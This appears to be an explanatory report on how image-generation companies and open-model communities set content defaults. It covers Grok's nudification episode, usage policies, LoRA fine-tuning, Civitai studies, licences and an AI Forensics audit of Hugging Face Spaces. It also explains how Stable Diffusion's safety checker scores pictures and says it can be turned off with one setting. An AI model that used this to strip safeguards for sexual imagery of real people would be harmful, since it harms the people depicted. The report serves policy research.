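The January restrictions had some effect. Researchers told WIRED that Grok seemed to be producing fewer "undressed" pictures of real people. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the new filters, which is fairly good evidence that the filters blocked some requests. But Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that the company had not demonstrated that its safeguards worked.

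xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions, but the pictures soon disappeared. SpaceX, which had become xAI's parent company, was days from selling shares to the public. In May it had warned investors that Grok's more permissive modes carried legal and reputational risks, and that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok. Press enquiries came directly before the removal, though the share sale can hardly have made the company less attentive.

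### Grok's written rules in December 2026

xAI now operates as SpaceXSI. The acceptable use policy that SpaceXSI (2026) put into effect on August 14 bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other alteration that places a real person in an intimate or sexual context. The second part closes the gap that Mashable had noticed, because a picture no longer has to be pornographic to break the rule.

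ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of company policies, has a version of xAI's policy saved on July 12 that already contains the ban on undressing, so xAI adopted the ban before the August revision. That version and the technical block in January are six months apart. Mashable had described the problem the previous August, well before X attached the generator to a public reply button.

As of December 2026, SpaceXSI has a written ban on sexualised pictures of real people but still permits sexual pictures of imaginary adults. The ban is as strict as its competitors' rules. WIRED's findings predate the August text, so they can't show how well the company enforces it now. However, WIRED found those pictures after X had announced an earlier prohibition.

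### Four companies' written rules

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* are the strictest of the four sets of rules below. They require everything to be "Safe For Work", partly because users can see one another's pictures by default. The table covers each company's written rules, which may differ from what its filters block.

| Subject | OpenAI, effective Nov 20, 2026 | Google, Dec 17, 2024, with undated Gemini guidelines | SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), effective Aug 14, 2026 | Midjourney, text archived Sept 11, 2026 |
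|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity | No general ban in the usage policies; bans non-consensual intimate content | Bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification; may make exceptions for art, education and science | No general ban; bans pornographic depictions of real people | Bans nudity and sexualised imagery, including people in showers |
| Real people | Bans using a likeness without consent in ways that could pass as authentic | Bans non-consensual intimate imagery and undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Bans undressing, sexualising, deceptively impersonating or defaming them | Bans images that could be used to harass, abuse or defame |
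| Political figures | No separate rule on likeness; bans political campaigning and election interference | No separate rule on likeness; bans deceptive claims about government or democratic processes | No separate rule | Bans campaign images and offensive or inflammatory images of public figures |
| Violence | Bans use for violence or terrorism; no general rule on fictional violence | Gemini should avoid gratuitous violence and excessive gore, real or fictional | Bans promoting serious harm to people; no general rule on fictional violence | Bans gore, including blood and pictures of someone being shot |
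| Copyrighted characters | No rule naming characters; bans attempts to infringe intellectual property | No rule naming characters; bans violating intellectual property rights | No rule naming characters; bans violating copyright or trademark law | The guidelines have no rule on them |

The companies' rules on political figures mostly restrict what a picture is used for. OpenAI and Midjourney both ban campaign images, but a filter usually can't detect whether a flattering portrait of a senator will end up on a leaflet. The rules on copyrighted characters are even vaguer. Three of the companies forbid infringement without saying which pictures infringe, so users have to try generating a character to find out whether the model will produce it.

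The companies' stated aims are no better a guide to how their products behave. OpenAI and SpaceXSI promise, in nearly the same words, to maximise users' control over how they use the service, but in June their products responded very differently to WIRED's prompts.

Midjourney warns that a prompt may break its rules even if the system doesn't block it, and Google admits that Gemini may sometimes produce content that its guidelines prohibit. Midjourney is also unusually frank about who decides, saying that it takes feedback seriously but that "our decision making process is not a democracy". As of October 21, ConductAtlas had recorded no change to Midjourney's text since first capturing it.

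### Runway changes its text to match its filters

A company whose filters don't match its written rules can also change the rules. Runway's March 2026 usage policy prohibited gore such as dismemberment, beheadings and exposed organs, according to ConductAtlas. Filmmakers use Runway's models to plan and produce scenes, and many respected films show a lot of blood.

On November 12, Runway revised its policies to make clear that sword fights, shootouts and horror are acceptable in fiction. gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026) describes this as bringing the written rules closer to what Runway's systems already allowed. Runway kept its limits on graphic gore without context, non-consensual scenarios and material that sexualises minors.

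The pressure on Runway apparently came from customers who found its moderation inconsistent or too strict for ordinary genre films. Clearer wording helps them even if the filters don't change, because a studio can plan a production around a rule it can read. Runway also gave users a way to report acceptable scenes that the filters block and forbidden ones that they miss. Reports of wrongly blocked scenes are particularly useful, since a company otherwise has little way of learning that it refused something harmless.

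### Adobe Firefly and several companies' defaults in one product

Each of the companies above sets the rules for its own models. Adobe complicates this by also offering other companies' models inside Firefly, its image-generation product. Adobe's *Commercially safe creative AI* promotes Firefly's own models as safe for business use, on the grounds that Adobe trains them only on content it has permission or rights to use. This choice of training data sets a default, and it may be the main reason for an advertising agency worried about copyright to choose Firefly.

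Adobe's promise about Firefly doesn't cover the partner models it also offers, such as Google's Nano Banana. In December 2025, a user asked on Adobe's forum whether Nano Banana images were cleared for commercial work (enricob20365327, 2025, *Partner Models for Commercial Use*). The reply was that customers could use partner models commercially, but without the assurance that comes with Firefly's models.

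At its MAX conference in November 2026, Adobe presented a line-up that included models from OpenAI, Google, ByteDance and Kling. Creative Bloq's *Is Adobe Firefly still a safe AI model* notes that each has its own terms and training history, and warns that designers may assume that what is true of Adobe's own models applies to every model in the app. Adobe explains the difference in its documentation, but Creative Bloq would like the explanation to appear at the point where users generate content.

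Legal cover also depends on the model. Adobe offers an indemnity for Firefly's own models, which is a promise to pay, under certain conditions, if someone sues a customer over a generated picture. In terms dated May 8, 2026, Adobe (2026) excludes other companies' models from that indemnity but covers a list of them under a separate supplement with its own conditions. An agency therefore has to check which model it is using as well as which product.

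A Firefly customer who picks another model from the menu changes the training data behind the picture, the look it tends to have and the terms that apply to it. Customers have more choice than they would in a product with a single model, but only among defaults that other companies have set.

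## How community fine-tuning changes an open model's defaults

People who use open-weight models can change a company's defaults by training the model on their own pictures, and they can publish the result for others to use. By January 2025, Civitai, the busiest site for sharing open image models, held 231,252 models, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025). About 10,000 were full checkpoints, and the rest were small add-ons such as LoRAs.

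### How a LoRA works

Most of a neural network's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix to get its output. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original matrices alone and trained a small correction to each one they wanted to adapt:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

- W is the matrix that the adapted model uses.
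- W₀ is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. It stays fixed during training.
- B is a new matrix with d rows and r columns.
- A is a new matrix with r rows and k columns.
- r is the rank, a small number that the person training the LoRA chooses.
- α (alpha) is a constant that scales the correction.

Matrix A condenses the layer's k input values into r values, and B expands those into changes to the d output values. At rank 16, the correction can respond to only 16 combinations of the input, however large the layer is. Hu and colleagues expected this to be enough because adapting a model to one task seems to need only a fairly simple change. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

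For a matrix with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, a rank of 16 gives these numbers:

| Matrix | Size | Values |
|---|---|---|
| W₀ (fixed) | 3,072 × 3,072 | 9,437,184 |
| B (trained) | 3,072 × 16 | 49,152 |
| A (trained) | 16 × 3,072 | 49,152 |
| B and A together | | 98,304 |

The LoRA trains about 1 percent as many values as full fine-tuning would. Its correction is scaled by α/r, so with r at 16, an α of 16 applies the correction in full and an α of 8 halves it.

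During training, a computer stores extra values for every weight it adjusts, so training fewer weights takes less memory. Hu and colleagues developed the method for language models and measured the savings on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The method cut the graphics memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With a rank of 4 and only some of the matrices adapted, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

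Image models are much smaller, but the arithmetic is similar. At two bytes per value, a rank-16 LoRA for 200 matrices like the one above takes up about 39 megabytes, compared with 3.8 gigabytes for the matrices. A hobbyist can train a LoRA this size on a home graphics card, upload it in seconds and store hundreds of them on one disk.

Small files also make defaults easy to swap. A user can load a LoRA, set its strength, add a second one, or remove both to get the original model back. Creators often teach a LoRA a trigger word that calls up its subject, but a loaded LoRA affects every prompt, even without the trigger word. A LoRA trained only on gloomy drawings of one character may darken pictures of other people too.

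A LoRA works only with models whose matrices have the right shapes. One made for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) won't load on Flux, so people who have collected SDXL LoRAs have a reason to stay with SDXL models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examined 63,288 image LoRAs on a large hub and found that only 1.5 percent were for Qwen-Image and 1.4 percent for Z-Image, both newer base models. Older models have had more time to accumulate LoRAs, so these figures understate how many people are switching.

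### Full fine-tunes and merges

A full fine-tune adjusts all the weights, so it suits larger changes, such as teaching a model thousands of cartoon characters, but it also takes far more computing power. KBlueLeaf reports in *Kohaku XL Zeta* that one fine-tune of SDXL took 430 hours, or about 18 days. When asked why the project still used SDXL, the developer replied that newer designs would need computing power that nobody had offered. A base model that hobbyists can afford to retrain may therefore get more community versions than a better one that they can't.

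Merging is much cheaper. The simplest kind takes a weighted average of two checkpoints:

W = (1 − λ)W₁ + λW₂

W₁ and W₂ are matching matrices from the two models, and λ (lambda) is the second model's share of the merge. If a weight is 0.20 in the first model and 0.60 in the second, a λ of 0.25 gives 0.30. Merging requires no images or training, so it takes minutes. It tends to work best when both models descend from the same base, because matching weights then still serve roughly the same function.

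A merge can have defaults that nobody chose, since its maker usually picks λ by looking at a few sample pictures. Merging also makes a default hard to trace. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people who make and share image models. One said that "there are no authentic models" on Civitai, since each one derives from others. Another described combining a model that is good at lighting with one that is good at high resolution. If the merged model also draws everyone with the same face, its maker may not know which source model caused it.

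### From SDXL to NoobAI

Developers build new models from popular checkpoints, so one team's choice of training images and captions can affect users of models several generations later. A line of anime models that began with SDXL is documented well enough to show this.

Stability AI launched SDXL 1.0 on July 26, 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The company's *Announcing SDXL 1.0* encouraged people to adapt the model with custom LoRAs and checkpoints, and said it should run on consumer graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. It also said users no longer needed to type words like "masterpiece" to get a good picture.

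| Model | Date | Built on | Pictures used to train or extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohaku XL Beta 5 | Uploaded November 2, 2023 | SDXL | 1.48 million from Danbooru |
| Illustrious v0.1 | Technical report September 2024 | Kohaku XL Beta 5 | 7.5 million from Danbooru |
| NoobAI-XL 1.0 | Data up to about October 23, 2024 | Illustrious v0.1 | All of Danbooru and e621 |
| ChenkinNoob-XL V0.2 | Released December 25, 2025 | NoobAI-XL 1.1 | Newer Danbooru pictures, up to November 23, 2025 |
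| ChenkinNoob-XL V0.5 | 2026 | NoobAI-XL 1.1 | 2.17 million more, mainly game concept art and Western pictures |

The upload record of KBlueLeaf's *kohaku-xl-beta5* (2023) gives the date for Kohaku, and the training notes in *Kohaku XL beta* give the number of pictures. Danbooru is a website where volunteers post anime pictures and tag them in great detail. A typical caption is a list such as "1girl, red dress, white background".

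Even in this line, the documents name different base models for Illustrious. Onoma AI's model page, *Illustrious XL v0.1*, lists Kohaku XL Beta 5 as the model it continued training from, while the technical report by Park, Koh and colleagues (2024), *Illustrious*, lists SDXL 1.0 as the base. SDXL is the more distant ancestor, so someone who read only the report would miss the earlier round of training on Danbooru.

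#### What Illustrious took from Danbooru

Danbooru has many more pictures of female characters than of male ones, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on it may draw men less well. The first version of their model also handled the prompt "1boy, doctor" badly, because "doctor" on Danbooru can mean the profession or a character called Doctor. The team says it fixed this in later versions by removing unfocused tags and adding synthetic pictures.

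During training, developers often leave out some of a picture's tags at random so that the model learns to work from less detailed prompts. But if the tag for nudity is left out, the model learns to associate a nude figure with a caption that doesn't mention nudity. Park and colleagues found that leaving out tags sometimes led to provocative pictures, so they kept every provocative tag. They report that users could then prevent such pictures by steering the model away from those tags or leaving them out of prompts, but they give no measurements.

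This choice makes the model less likely to draw nudity unasked and presumably better at drawing it on request. A developer who filters nudity out of the training data tries to prevent both unrequested and requested nudity.

Onoma AI released Illustrious v0.1 in two versions. It recommends GUIDED, which has minimal safety controls, for ordinary use, and describes the other, which lacks them, as a possible base for future models. Model creators who follow this advice therefore start without the controls. Hugging Face listed 280 fine-tunes and 32 merges descended from the release, which had 24,364 downloads a month at the time.

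#### How "masterpiece" became a tag

Illustrious brought back "masterpiece", a prompt word that Stability AI had called unnecessary. Its developers ranked pictures by their Danbooru scores and added a quality tag to each caption, with "masterpiece" for roughly the top 8 percent and "worst quality" for the bottom 8. Typing "masterpiece" therefore steers the model toward whatever high-scoring Danbooru pictures have in common.

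NoobAI changed what the tag "masterpiece" means. Its developers ranked pictures by popularity, adjusted for each picture's source, rating and age, and gave the tag to the top 5 percent, according to Laxhar Lab's *noobai XL 1.0*. They wanted their tags to follow what users had liked in recent years. ChenkinNoob's developers added a tag for the 100,000 most-liked posts on Danbooru, according to the V0.2 page (ChenkinNoob, 2025).

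These tags work similarly to preference tuning, but the ratings come from people who clicked "like" on the website Danbooru, with no intention of training a model, instead of from hired raters. People generating images can leave the tags out, but it is harder for them to avoid a taste that tuning has built into every picture.

#### Defaults that users have to paste in

Laxhar Lab also trained NoobAI on e621, a site for furry art, which shows animals with human features. To keep unwanted e621 characteristics out of ordinary anime pictures, the lab relies partly on the negative prompt, a list of things for the software to steer away from as it generates an image. The suggested negative prompt includes "nsfw" (not safe for work), "furry", "anthro" and "mammal". The suggested main prompt includes "masterpiece" and "safe".

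NoobAI's documented default against sexual content is a few words of suggested prompt text that users can paste in or delete. Someone who types only "1girl" instead of copying the suggested text may not get the behaviour the developers intended. A website that runs the model for visitors could add the words automatically, which would be a kind of prompt rewriting.

Later developers inherit such choices. ChenkinNoob's team works independently of Laxhar Lab, but more than a year after NoobAI's training data ended, it still advised users of V0.2 to put "e621" and "Furry" in the negative prompt. The team says that for V0.5 it removed data that differed too much from its core anime pictures and consulted game artists about complex clothing and unusual viewpoints. It also says the new version no longer has the "cheap AI-generated look" of earlier anime models. V0.5's suggested negative prompt no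 longer includes e621 or furry art, but it still begins with "nsfw".

This kind of inheritance is common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models of all types on Hugging Face and found that models in the same family resemble one another more than unrelated models do. It also found that derivatives tend to have shorter descriptions than their parents, with more templated and automatically generated text, so the pages of models further from their base are likely to explain less.

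### What people publish on Civitai

Wagner and Cetinic's 2026 study in *Big Data & Society* gives the broadest picture of what the community makes. They collected records of 231,252 models and 40.6 million images that users posted publicly on Civitai between November 2022 and December 2024. Civitai rates each image from PG to XXX using automatic classifiers and human review. Wagner and Cetinic counted everything above PG as NSFW.

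| Month | Images posted | Above PG | PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 26,789 | 11,051 (41%) | 15,738 |
| January 2024 | 817,261 | 478,818 (59%) | 338,443 |
| June 2024 | 2,968,333 | 2,358,802 (79%) | 609,531 |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 4,405,664 (80%) | 1,134,109 |

The share of images rated above PG nearly doubled in two years, with most of the increase in the first half of 2024, and then levelled off. This share overstates the amount of pornography because the PG-13 category includes revealing clothes and violence. The number of PG images also grew about 72-fold, so sexual content grew faster than other uses of the site but did not displace them.

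The people in the pictures were mostly young women. Wagner and Cetinic ran an age and gender classifier on about 40,000 of the images and found more than six female figures for every male figure. The average estimated age was 24 for women and 31 for men. Wagner and Cetinic caution that such classifiers make uneven errors, and that nudity filters wrongly flag women more often than men.

#### Testing the popular checkpoints

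Posted images reflect what users asked for as well as what the models draw by default. To isolate the defaults, Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded checkpoints the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same settings. The models mostly drew women nude and often drew men in professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which most of the ten descend from, also drew men and women differently, but the difference was smaller.

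This is good evidence that popular fine-tunes have changed what people get by default. It doesn't show that fine-tuning usually sexualises women, because Wagner and Cetinic chose the ten models by popularity, and some of them specialise in sexual content. They also describe the pattern without counting pictures. But people do use these models, and the top one, Realistic Vision, had more than 1.5 million downloads.

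Closed models probably contribute to the high share of sexual content on Civitai, because people can get an ordinary landscape from ChatGPT but have to look elsewhere for pornography. We therefore can't infer from Civitai's numbers what open models in general are used for, especially since people who run a model at home may never post the results.

#### Captions written by a tagger

Fine-tuners usually caption their training images with an automatic tagger rather than by hand, and several popular taggers take their vocabulary from Danbooru. Wagner and Cetinic looked at the 40,000 most downloaded items on Civitai and could identify the captioning system for about 11,000. More than 70 percent of these matched Danbooru-based taggers, compared with 14 percent for a captioning tool that writes ordinary sentences. The Danbooru-based taggers had even been used on photographs of real people.

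About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category, and about 5.6 percent had tags that usually denote sexualised drawings of children. A model's creator may never have looked at these tags, and tags can be inaccurate. Accurate tags can also help users exclude content, as the Illustrious team found. But a model trained on a vocabulary with many words for sex and few for nature or art history learns finer distinctions about sex than about those other subjects.

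#### Models of real people

Civitai flagged 33,804 of the add-ons, or 15.3 percent, as imitating a real person. After removing fictional characters, groups and duplicates, Wagner and Cetinic counted 16,078 different people. Actors were the largest category. Adult performers came second among women, and public figures second among men. The professions are a language model's guesses from names and tags, so the ranking is approximate.

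Wagner and Cetinic call all of these deepfake adapters. Making one without the consent of the person depicted is serious whatever the purpose, but the count doesn't show how many people used the adapters to make sexual pictures. Civitai's rules at the time prohibited posting explicit images of real people, but the site couldn't control what users did with a model after downloading it. Because LoRAs can be combined, someone else can use a likeness to make a sexual picture even if the person who trained it didn't intend that.

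### Adapting models to neglected subjects

The same method lets people fill gaps that a base model's developer overlooked or had no commercial reason to fix. One creator told Kang and colleagues that when he prompted SDXL for a hanbok, a traditional Korean costume, it produced something unrelated or a Japanese kimono. He collected pictures of hanbok, tagged them by hand and fine-tuned a model on them.

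A hair designer in the same study made a model for Afro hair textures. He bought pictures from a salon in person because he wanted clear rights to them. A graphic designer made one for African-inspired art, and a physiotherapist made one for educational materials. A clinic or charity that needs a few hundred consistent illustrations, such as picture cards for people who have trouble reading, might be able to afford a LoRA but could not afford a new base model.

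Artistic styles are easier to find. *Spanning the Visual Analogy Space with a Weight Basis of LoRAs* (2026) tested a way of combining LoRAs on 18 that people had shared on Hugging Face, including ones for gouache, watercolour, mosaic, pencil drawing and marble sculpture. Each LoRA gives its user a new default look without changing the base model for anyone else.

The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the evidence for sexual content. Kang and colleagues recorded what creators said about their models but did not test the models. A simple test would be to generate a hundred pictures of "hanbok" with a model before and after fine-tuning and ask Koreans how many are right. The harms are also more visible in the data than the benefits, because Civitai's ratings make nudity easy to count across millions of images, while no comparable label marks a garment that a model finally gets right.

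### How creators decide what to release

All 19 creators in Kang and colleagues' study lived in the United States and had released image models. Making models was a hobby alongside another job for 17 of them, and two took commissions. The interviews lasted 75 to 90 minutes and covered how the creators worked, what they thought of a guideline based on Civitai's safety rules, and what they would change about the sites.

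Most of the model creators first considered their audience, looking at trends and at what was already available. One would not release a model if a similar one was already online. Before publishing, some tested prompts that users were likely to type, along with forbidden words. Testing matters because a model can inherit problems from the models it is built on. One woman had occasionally encountered harmful content when combining other people's models, so she now tests them first.

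Demand can also encourage creators to make offensive content. A creator of superhero models said that "ethics are boring", that audiences often want sexually or politically offensive pictures, and that creators supply them to get attention.

#### Site rules and licences

Twelve of the creators agreed that sites should ban models capable of serious harm, such as generating sexual images of children. Seven objected to strict rules, partly because they could not guarantee what their models would produce when other people used them. One, who made memes of football players, thought a ban on models of real people would be unfair to him. Several found the guideline too vague to follow because it called for care with certain content but gave no method for checking training images for it.

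Licences had less effect on what people did. A derivative normally inherits the licence of the model it builds on, and creators add their own requests, usually for credit, but have little means of enforcing them. One creator found pornographic images that others had made with his model against his wishes. Many creators also collected pictures from the internet without checking the licences. One argued that this was acceptable because the models transform their sources and very rarely reproduce them.

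#### Peers

Seventeen of the 19 creators relied heavily on others, 14 of them mainly through Discord, a chat service with many private groups. Members suggested base models, spotted errors and commented on drafts. The hair designer, for example, asked his group whether pictures of Muslim women's hairstyles were religiously appropriate. Six creators shared some models only with people they trusted, so a hub's rules never applied to those releases.

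Kang and colleagues conclude that community norms shape creators' sense of responsibility more than formal policies do. That seems right for the people they interviewed. A group can expel somebody for copying a member's model, and creators who depend on the group for help take this seriously. A site's policy mattered more narrowly, because it determined what creators could publish there.

The study probably makes creators look more careful than they are on average. People who make abusive models have little reason to volunteer for an interview about responsible development, and the researchers noticed in their pilot interviews that participants tended to give socially acceptable answers.

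The groups' own rules also had a large gap because they mostly protected members from having their work copied or sold without credit. One creator said his group did not strictly enforce bans on models capable of explicit harm unless the harm affected a member. If someone trains a LoRA on an actor's face, the group might not enforce its ban, since the actor is unlikely to be a member.

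## What reaches the user of an open model: licences, shipped software and hosted tools

Anyone with the means can fine-tune an open-weight model, but the original developer still attaches conditions to the weights and ships software with them. Many people use the model through a program or web page written by someone else, who decides whether to keep the developer's software.

### What three developers' terms require

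An acceptable use policy lists what a developer forbids people to do with its model. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes such policies as common across digital technologies but unevenly enforced.

Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applies to everyone who uses the company's models, including people who run the weights on their own computers. Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of its FLUX [dev] models under its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* and sells a separate licence to businesses. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen-Image in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence (Willison, *Qwen-Image*, 2025).

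Stability AI and Black Forest Labs both forbid non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Their other terms differ a good deal. Qwen-Image's licence has no content rules.

| Subject | Stability AI | FLUX [dev] models | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Bans NCII, CSAM, illegal pornography and content relating to sexual acts | Bans NCII, CSAM and other unlawful content | No rule |
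| Filters | Bans deliberately bypassing built-in safeguards | Requires filters or a review of the pictures; bans removing the company's protections | No rule |
| Commercial use of the model | Same content rules apply | Needs a separate licence | Allowed |
| If the user breaks the content rules | The company may suspend or end access to its products | The licence ends automatically | Does not apply |

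Stability AI's policy doesn't mention nudity as such, so it seems to allow a life drawing. It forbids a picture of two imaginary adults having sex, even if the user generates it at home and never shares it. When Stability AI removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, its founder pointed out that users could fine-tune the model themselves. They still can, but the company's current terms restrict what they may do with the result.

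The FLUX licence lets people choose between running filters against unlawful or infringing pictures and having someone review each picture before it goes to anybody else. A hobbyist who looks at each picture before posting it appears to meet the second condition, while a website that generates thousands of pictures a day would need a filter in practice. The licence also forbids people to remove protections that Black Forest Labs uses with the model, but it doesn't explain how this fits with the freedom to rely on review instead of the supplied filters. Businesses that pay to run the model themselves have the same choice under the company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*.

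The licence doesn't count use in direct interaction with end users as non-commercial, even if nobody pays, so a strict reading would exclude a free public web page that runs the model for visitors. Yet Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists 69 Spaces that use it. Some of their makers may have permission, but probably not all of them do.

Alibaba's Qwen-Image comes with far fewer conditions. Companies can use it commercially, modify it and redistribute it if they give credit and include the licence text, according to VentureBeat's *Qwen-Image is a powerful, open source new AI image generator*. The law still applies to what people make with it, but the licence gives Alibaba no grounds to object to a lawful picture.

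A developer can also change its terms from one model to the next. According to a reference page at rgb.ir, Black Forest Labs released the smaller of its two FLUX.2 klein models under Apache 2.0 and the larger under the non-commercial licence, so the filtering requirement in that licence covers only the larger one. Alibaba initially offered Qwen-Image-2.0 only through its own services, though The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy and PowerPoint slides with near-perfect text accuracy* reported that most users expected the weights to follow.

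### How far developers can enforce their terms

Anyone downloading FLUX.2 [dev] from Hugging Face has to log in, share contact details and accept the licence. Black Forest Labs says it may also contact known deployers at random to check that they have filters or reviewers. The Hugging Face page has shown more than 223,000 downloads in a month. Some of these are repeat downloads, but the company can hardly check more than a small fraction of them. The licence also lets people share copies for non-commercial purposes, so Black Forest Labs may never learn who has the model.

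Someone who breaks the FLUX licence loses the right to use the model, though the files keep working. Black Forest Labs says it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, but it doesn't name any of them. The result of Stability AI's policy was easier to see. Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from the image generator on its site on July 30, 2025, the day before the policy took effect. Civitai said in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it had to act immediately to remain compliant.

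Civitai has customers and a reputation to protect, so the risk of breaking Stability AI's terms was enough to make it act. Stability AI is unlikely to notice private users, but its terms still affect them indirectly, because fewer sites let them use the model without installing it.

### How Stable Diffusion's safety checker works

Stable Diffusion came with a program called the safety checker, which inspects each finished picture for sexual content. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to turn the picture into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents what the picture shows. The checker also holds 17 stored embeddings, one for each concept it looks for. It compares the picture with every one of them and calculates a score:

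s_i = cos(v, c_i) − t_i + a

- v is the picture's embedding.
- c_i is the stored embedding of concept i.
- cos(v, c_i) is the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
- t_i is the threshold for concept i.
- a is an adjustment, which is normally 0.

If any score is above 0, the checker flags the picture, and the standard software returns a black image in its place.

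Three further embeddings relate to children. If a picture is close enough to any of them, the checker becomes stricter by raising the adjustment a to 0.01. For example, if a picture's similarity to one of the 17 concepts is 0.195 and the threshold is 0.200, the score is −0.005 and the picture passes. With the adjustment, the score becomes 0.005 and the checker flags the picture.

The developers published the concepts only as numbers, so outsiders had to work out what they stood for by trying words until the embeddings matched. All 17 turned out to be sexual, so the checker does not check for gore or hateful symbols. It measures only what a picture resembles, so a charcoal nude and a pornographic photograph can both score above 0. It has no information about whether the person shown is real or agreed to the picture.

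The checker runs after the image model has finished, and the model works equally well without it. Users of Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image models, can turn it off with one setting. ComfyUI doesn't run it unless somebody adds it. Visitors to a hosted tool can't change its code, so they can't turn the checker off.

FLUX.2 [dev] ships with filters that check requests and finished pictures for sexual content and intellectual property infringement. People who run the model can leave these out too, whatever the licence requires, so Black Forest Labs also tried to build limits into the weights. It filtered sexual content out of the training data, then fine-tuned the model several times to resist requests for CSAM and NCII, including requests that start from an uploaded photograph. Before the release, outside testers compared the model with other open-weight models on about 2,800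 prompts. Black Forest Labs reports that FLUX.2 [dev] resisted better than the leading ones, but it gives no failure rates.

### What AI Forensics found on Hugging Face

In a summer 2026 audit for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, Bouchaud and Semenzin examined whether the makers of Hugging Face Spaces had used filters like these.

They began with the source code. On June 25, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the code of those that produce images or video. A letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) gives the number reviewed as nearly 500. Only 3 percent, or about 15, had code to check the finished picture, typically with Stable Diffusion's safety checker. None checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph.

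A language model can misread code, and this review could find only checks that makers had written into the Spaces' own code. A Space may therefore look unmoderated even though a company filters its requests on the company's servers, or the model's developer trained it to resist sexual requests. The review also left out private and gated Spaces.

Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked in plain words for an undressed version, which seven of the nine produced.

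The researchers didn't try to get around any protection, so the result is about the models' defaults. One prompt and one picture aren't enough to tell how often each model would comply, and nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site. Even so, a tool meant to prevent undressing should refuse the plainest request. Most of these popular editors lacked a permission default that ChatGPT and Gemini had.

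To find out what people ask such tools to do, the researchers put their own image-editing Spaces online for a week and logged the requests. They did not present the Spaces as sexual tools, and every user got an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages, which they sorted with Google's Gemma 4. The numbers in the last column are calculated from their percentages.

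| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of those | 622 |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable person, such as a celebrity | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

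About six in ten requests were attempts to undress or sexualise someone in a picture, and few of the targets were famous. Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the targets were real people rather than AI-generated, so the 655 requests are not a count of attempted non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

The percentages also depend on the accuracy of Gemma's classifications. The researchers checked some of them by hand but don't report an error rate. Errors matter most for the requests about minors, because Gemma sometimes had to estimate a person's age from a picture, and a few dozen mistakes would change the result completely.

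To protect users, the researchers did not record accounts or internet addresses, so nobody knows whether the 1,081 submissions came from a thousand people or from far fewer who kept trying. The error message may have encouraged some users to reword and resend a request, and removing duplicates would not catch the reworded versions.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73 percent as a lower bound, since Spaces that advertise sexual editing would presumably attract more of it. But the figure may also be biased upward, because people who want to remove a background can use ChatGPT or a well-known editor, while those whom such tools have refused have a reason to try every new Space. The share for established image editors on Hugging Face could therefore be lower, but it would have to be very much lower before a maker could reasonably call such requests unexpected.

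### Hugging Face's reply and Senator Hassan's questions

Hugging Face's content policy already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. According to press coverage cited in the Joint Economic Committee's letter, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

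The second statement is plausible, because Spaces are separate programs written in different ways by different people, and one filter would not easily fit them all. But Hugging Face could find out whether a tool undresses people by trying it on a test picture, without reading users' prompts. On August 5, AI Forensics announced a prototype that does this automatically, and said that it had already identified Spaces capable of producing NCII. Hugging Face would have to repeat the test, since a maker could change the code after passing it, but this would still be much less work than scanning every request.

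Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the committee, had written to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on July 30, two days after the audit appeared. Several of her questions were about the company's own work:

- what review a Space went through before it became public
- how many tools Hugging Face had found that could generate NCII, and how many it had removed
- whether it had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs, and what had prevented it
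- how a person shown in such a picture could report the tool that made it

Hassan also asked Hugging Face to explain the roles of the company, the Space's operator, the developer of the underlying model and any outside service provider in preventing misuse. This is probably the hardest question in the letter, because any of the four might have prevented a given picture and each can blame the other three. For example, the developer can say that its licence forbids NCII, and the operator can say that they only put somebody else's model on a web page.

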